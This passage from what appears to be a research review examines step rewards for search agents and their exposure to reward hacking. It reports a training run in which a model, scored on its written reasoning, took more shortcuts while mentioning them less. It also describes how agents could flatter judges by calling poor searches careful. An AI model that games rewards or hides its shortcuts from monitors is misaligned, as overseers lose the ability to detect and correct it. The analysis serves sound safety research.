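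PURE is less suitable for agents that can recover from mistakes. One bad line usually ruins a proof, but an agent can run a useless search and still succeed. In the successful film attempt, the changes in value were +0.3, 0, +0.4 and +0.1. Their minimum is zero, the same as for an attempt in which no step changed the value. If the agent finds the biography but misreads it, the final change is −0.9, and taking the minimum also applies this penalty to the searches that worked. PURE works better with scores for correctness than with changes in value. Zhang lists extending it to agents as future work.

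### IGPO's resistance to exploitation

Wang and colleagues describe IGPO's information-gain reward as "not subject to reward hacking", meaning agents cannot exploit it. Their main evidence is that agents trained on information gain alone did slightly better than agents trained with GRPO on outcome rewards. An easily exploited reward would usually have made training collapse, but stable training does not rule out slower exploitation. PURE also looked stable for more than 200 training steps before it failed.

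The logarithm in the reward gives some protection against rewarding unsupported confidence. Suppose an agent is 70 percent sure of one answer and 30 percent sure of another, and its confidence matches how often it is right. Without searching, it writes in its reasoning that the first answer must be correct, which raises that answer's probability to 95 percent. The average log-probability of the correct answer then falls from −0.61 to −0.93, because the loss when the agent is wrong outweighs the gain when it is right. If the reward used plain probability, the same claim would raise the average from 0.58 to 0.68. The protection is weaker if the agent's confidence is inaccurate, and normalization can change the comparison.

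In an appendix, Wang and colleagues test whether IGPO's agents reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. They took questions that both the IGPO and GRPO agents had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer each answer from the reasoning alone. With the smaller agents, Gemini succeeded 94.6 percent of the time for IGPO and 91.2 percent for GRPO. With the larger ones, the figures were 92.0 and 89.0 percent.

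This shows that IGPO's reasoning contained slightly more information about the answer, but it is weak evidence about exploitation. The test left out every question that either agent got wrong, where exploitation would be easiest to see. It also measures how well a model can predict the answer from the transcript, which is close to what IGPO rewards. An unsupported guess in the reasoning could make the answer easy to predict.

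Another argument in the appendix is that an agent relying on misleading shortcuts would improve less on unfamiliar datasets, whereas IGPO's relative gains over GRPO were larger there. The larger model improved by 13.7 percent on unfamiliar datasets and 12.6 percent on familiar ones. However, GRPO scored lower on the unfamiliar datasets, so the same gain in points is a larger percentage. Based on the scores in the paper's main results, the larger model gained 7.9 points on unfamiliar datasets and 8.6 on familiar ones, while the smaller model gained 16.5 and 16.7. The gains therefore carried over well to unfamiliar data but were not larger there.

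A second appendix examines IGPO's failures. IGPO scored lower than GRPO on 3.6 percent of test questions, higher on 48.3 percent, and the same on the rest. Wang and colleagues blame the failures mainly on ambiguous training questions, such as one asking for the author of *Childhood*, a title shared by several books. They consider this a flaw in the data rather than the algorithm, but acknowledge that IGPO amplifies such errors because it scores every turn, not only the final result, against the single listed answer.

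The 3.6 percent figure covers only questions on which the final answer got worse, so it also does not measure how often the turn rewards were wrong. An agent can receive a misleading reward for one search and still answer correctly. Finding those cases would require changing individual searches and rerunning the task.

### When the score depends on written reasoning

Many step rewards cover the whole response, including the reasoning before the action. If the score depends on the content of that reasoning, an agent can raise it by changing how it describes its behavior. Google studied this effect in a training run where the scoring included the model's written reasoning.

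Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicated shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

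In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests the model became less open because its reasoning affected the score, not simply because it trained for longer.

Step rewards can also favor an agent that describes a poor search as careful and well planned. This could happen with CriticSearch, whose judge reads the full trajectory, and with iStar, whose reward model scores the words of the reasoning together with the action. IG-Search is less exposed because it compares transcripts with the same reasoning before the query but different search results, and gives the bonus only to the query.

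Developers also read an agent's reasoning to check whether it is exploiting a reward. Once training has taught the agent to leave out incriminating remarks, their absence is weak evidence that it is behaving well. Developers can also check the files, database entries or purchases the agent made, without relying on what it wrote about them.
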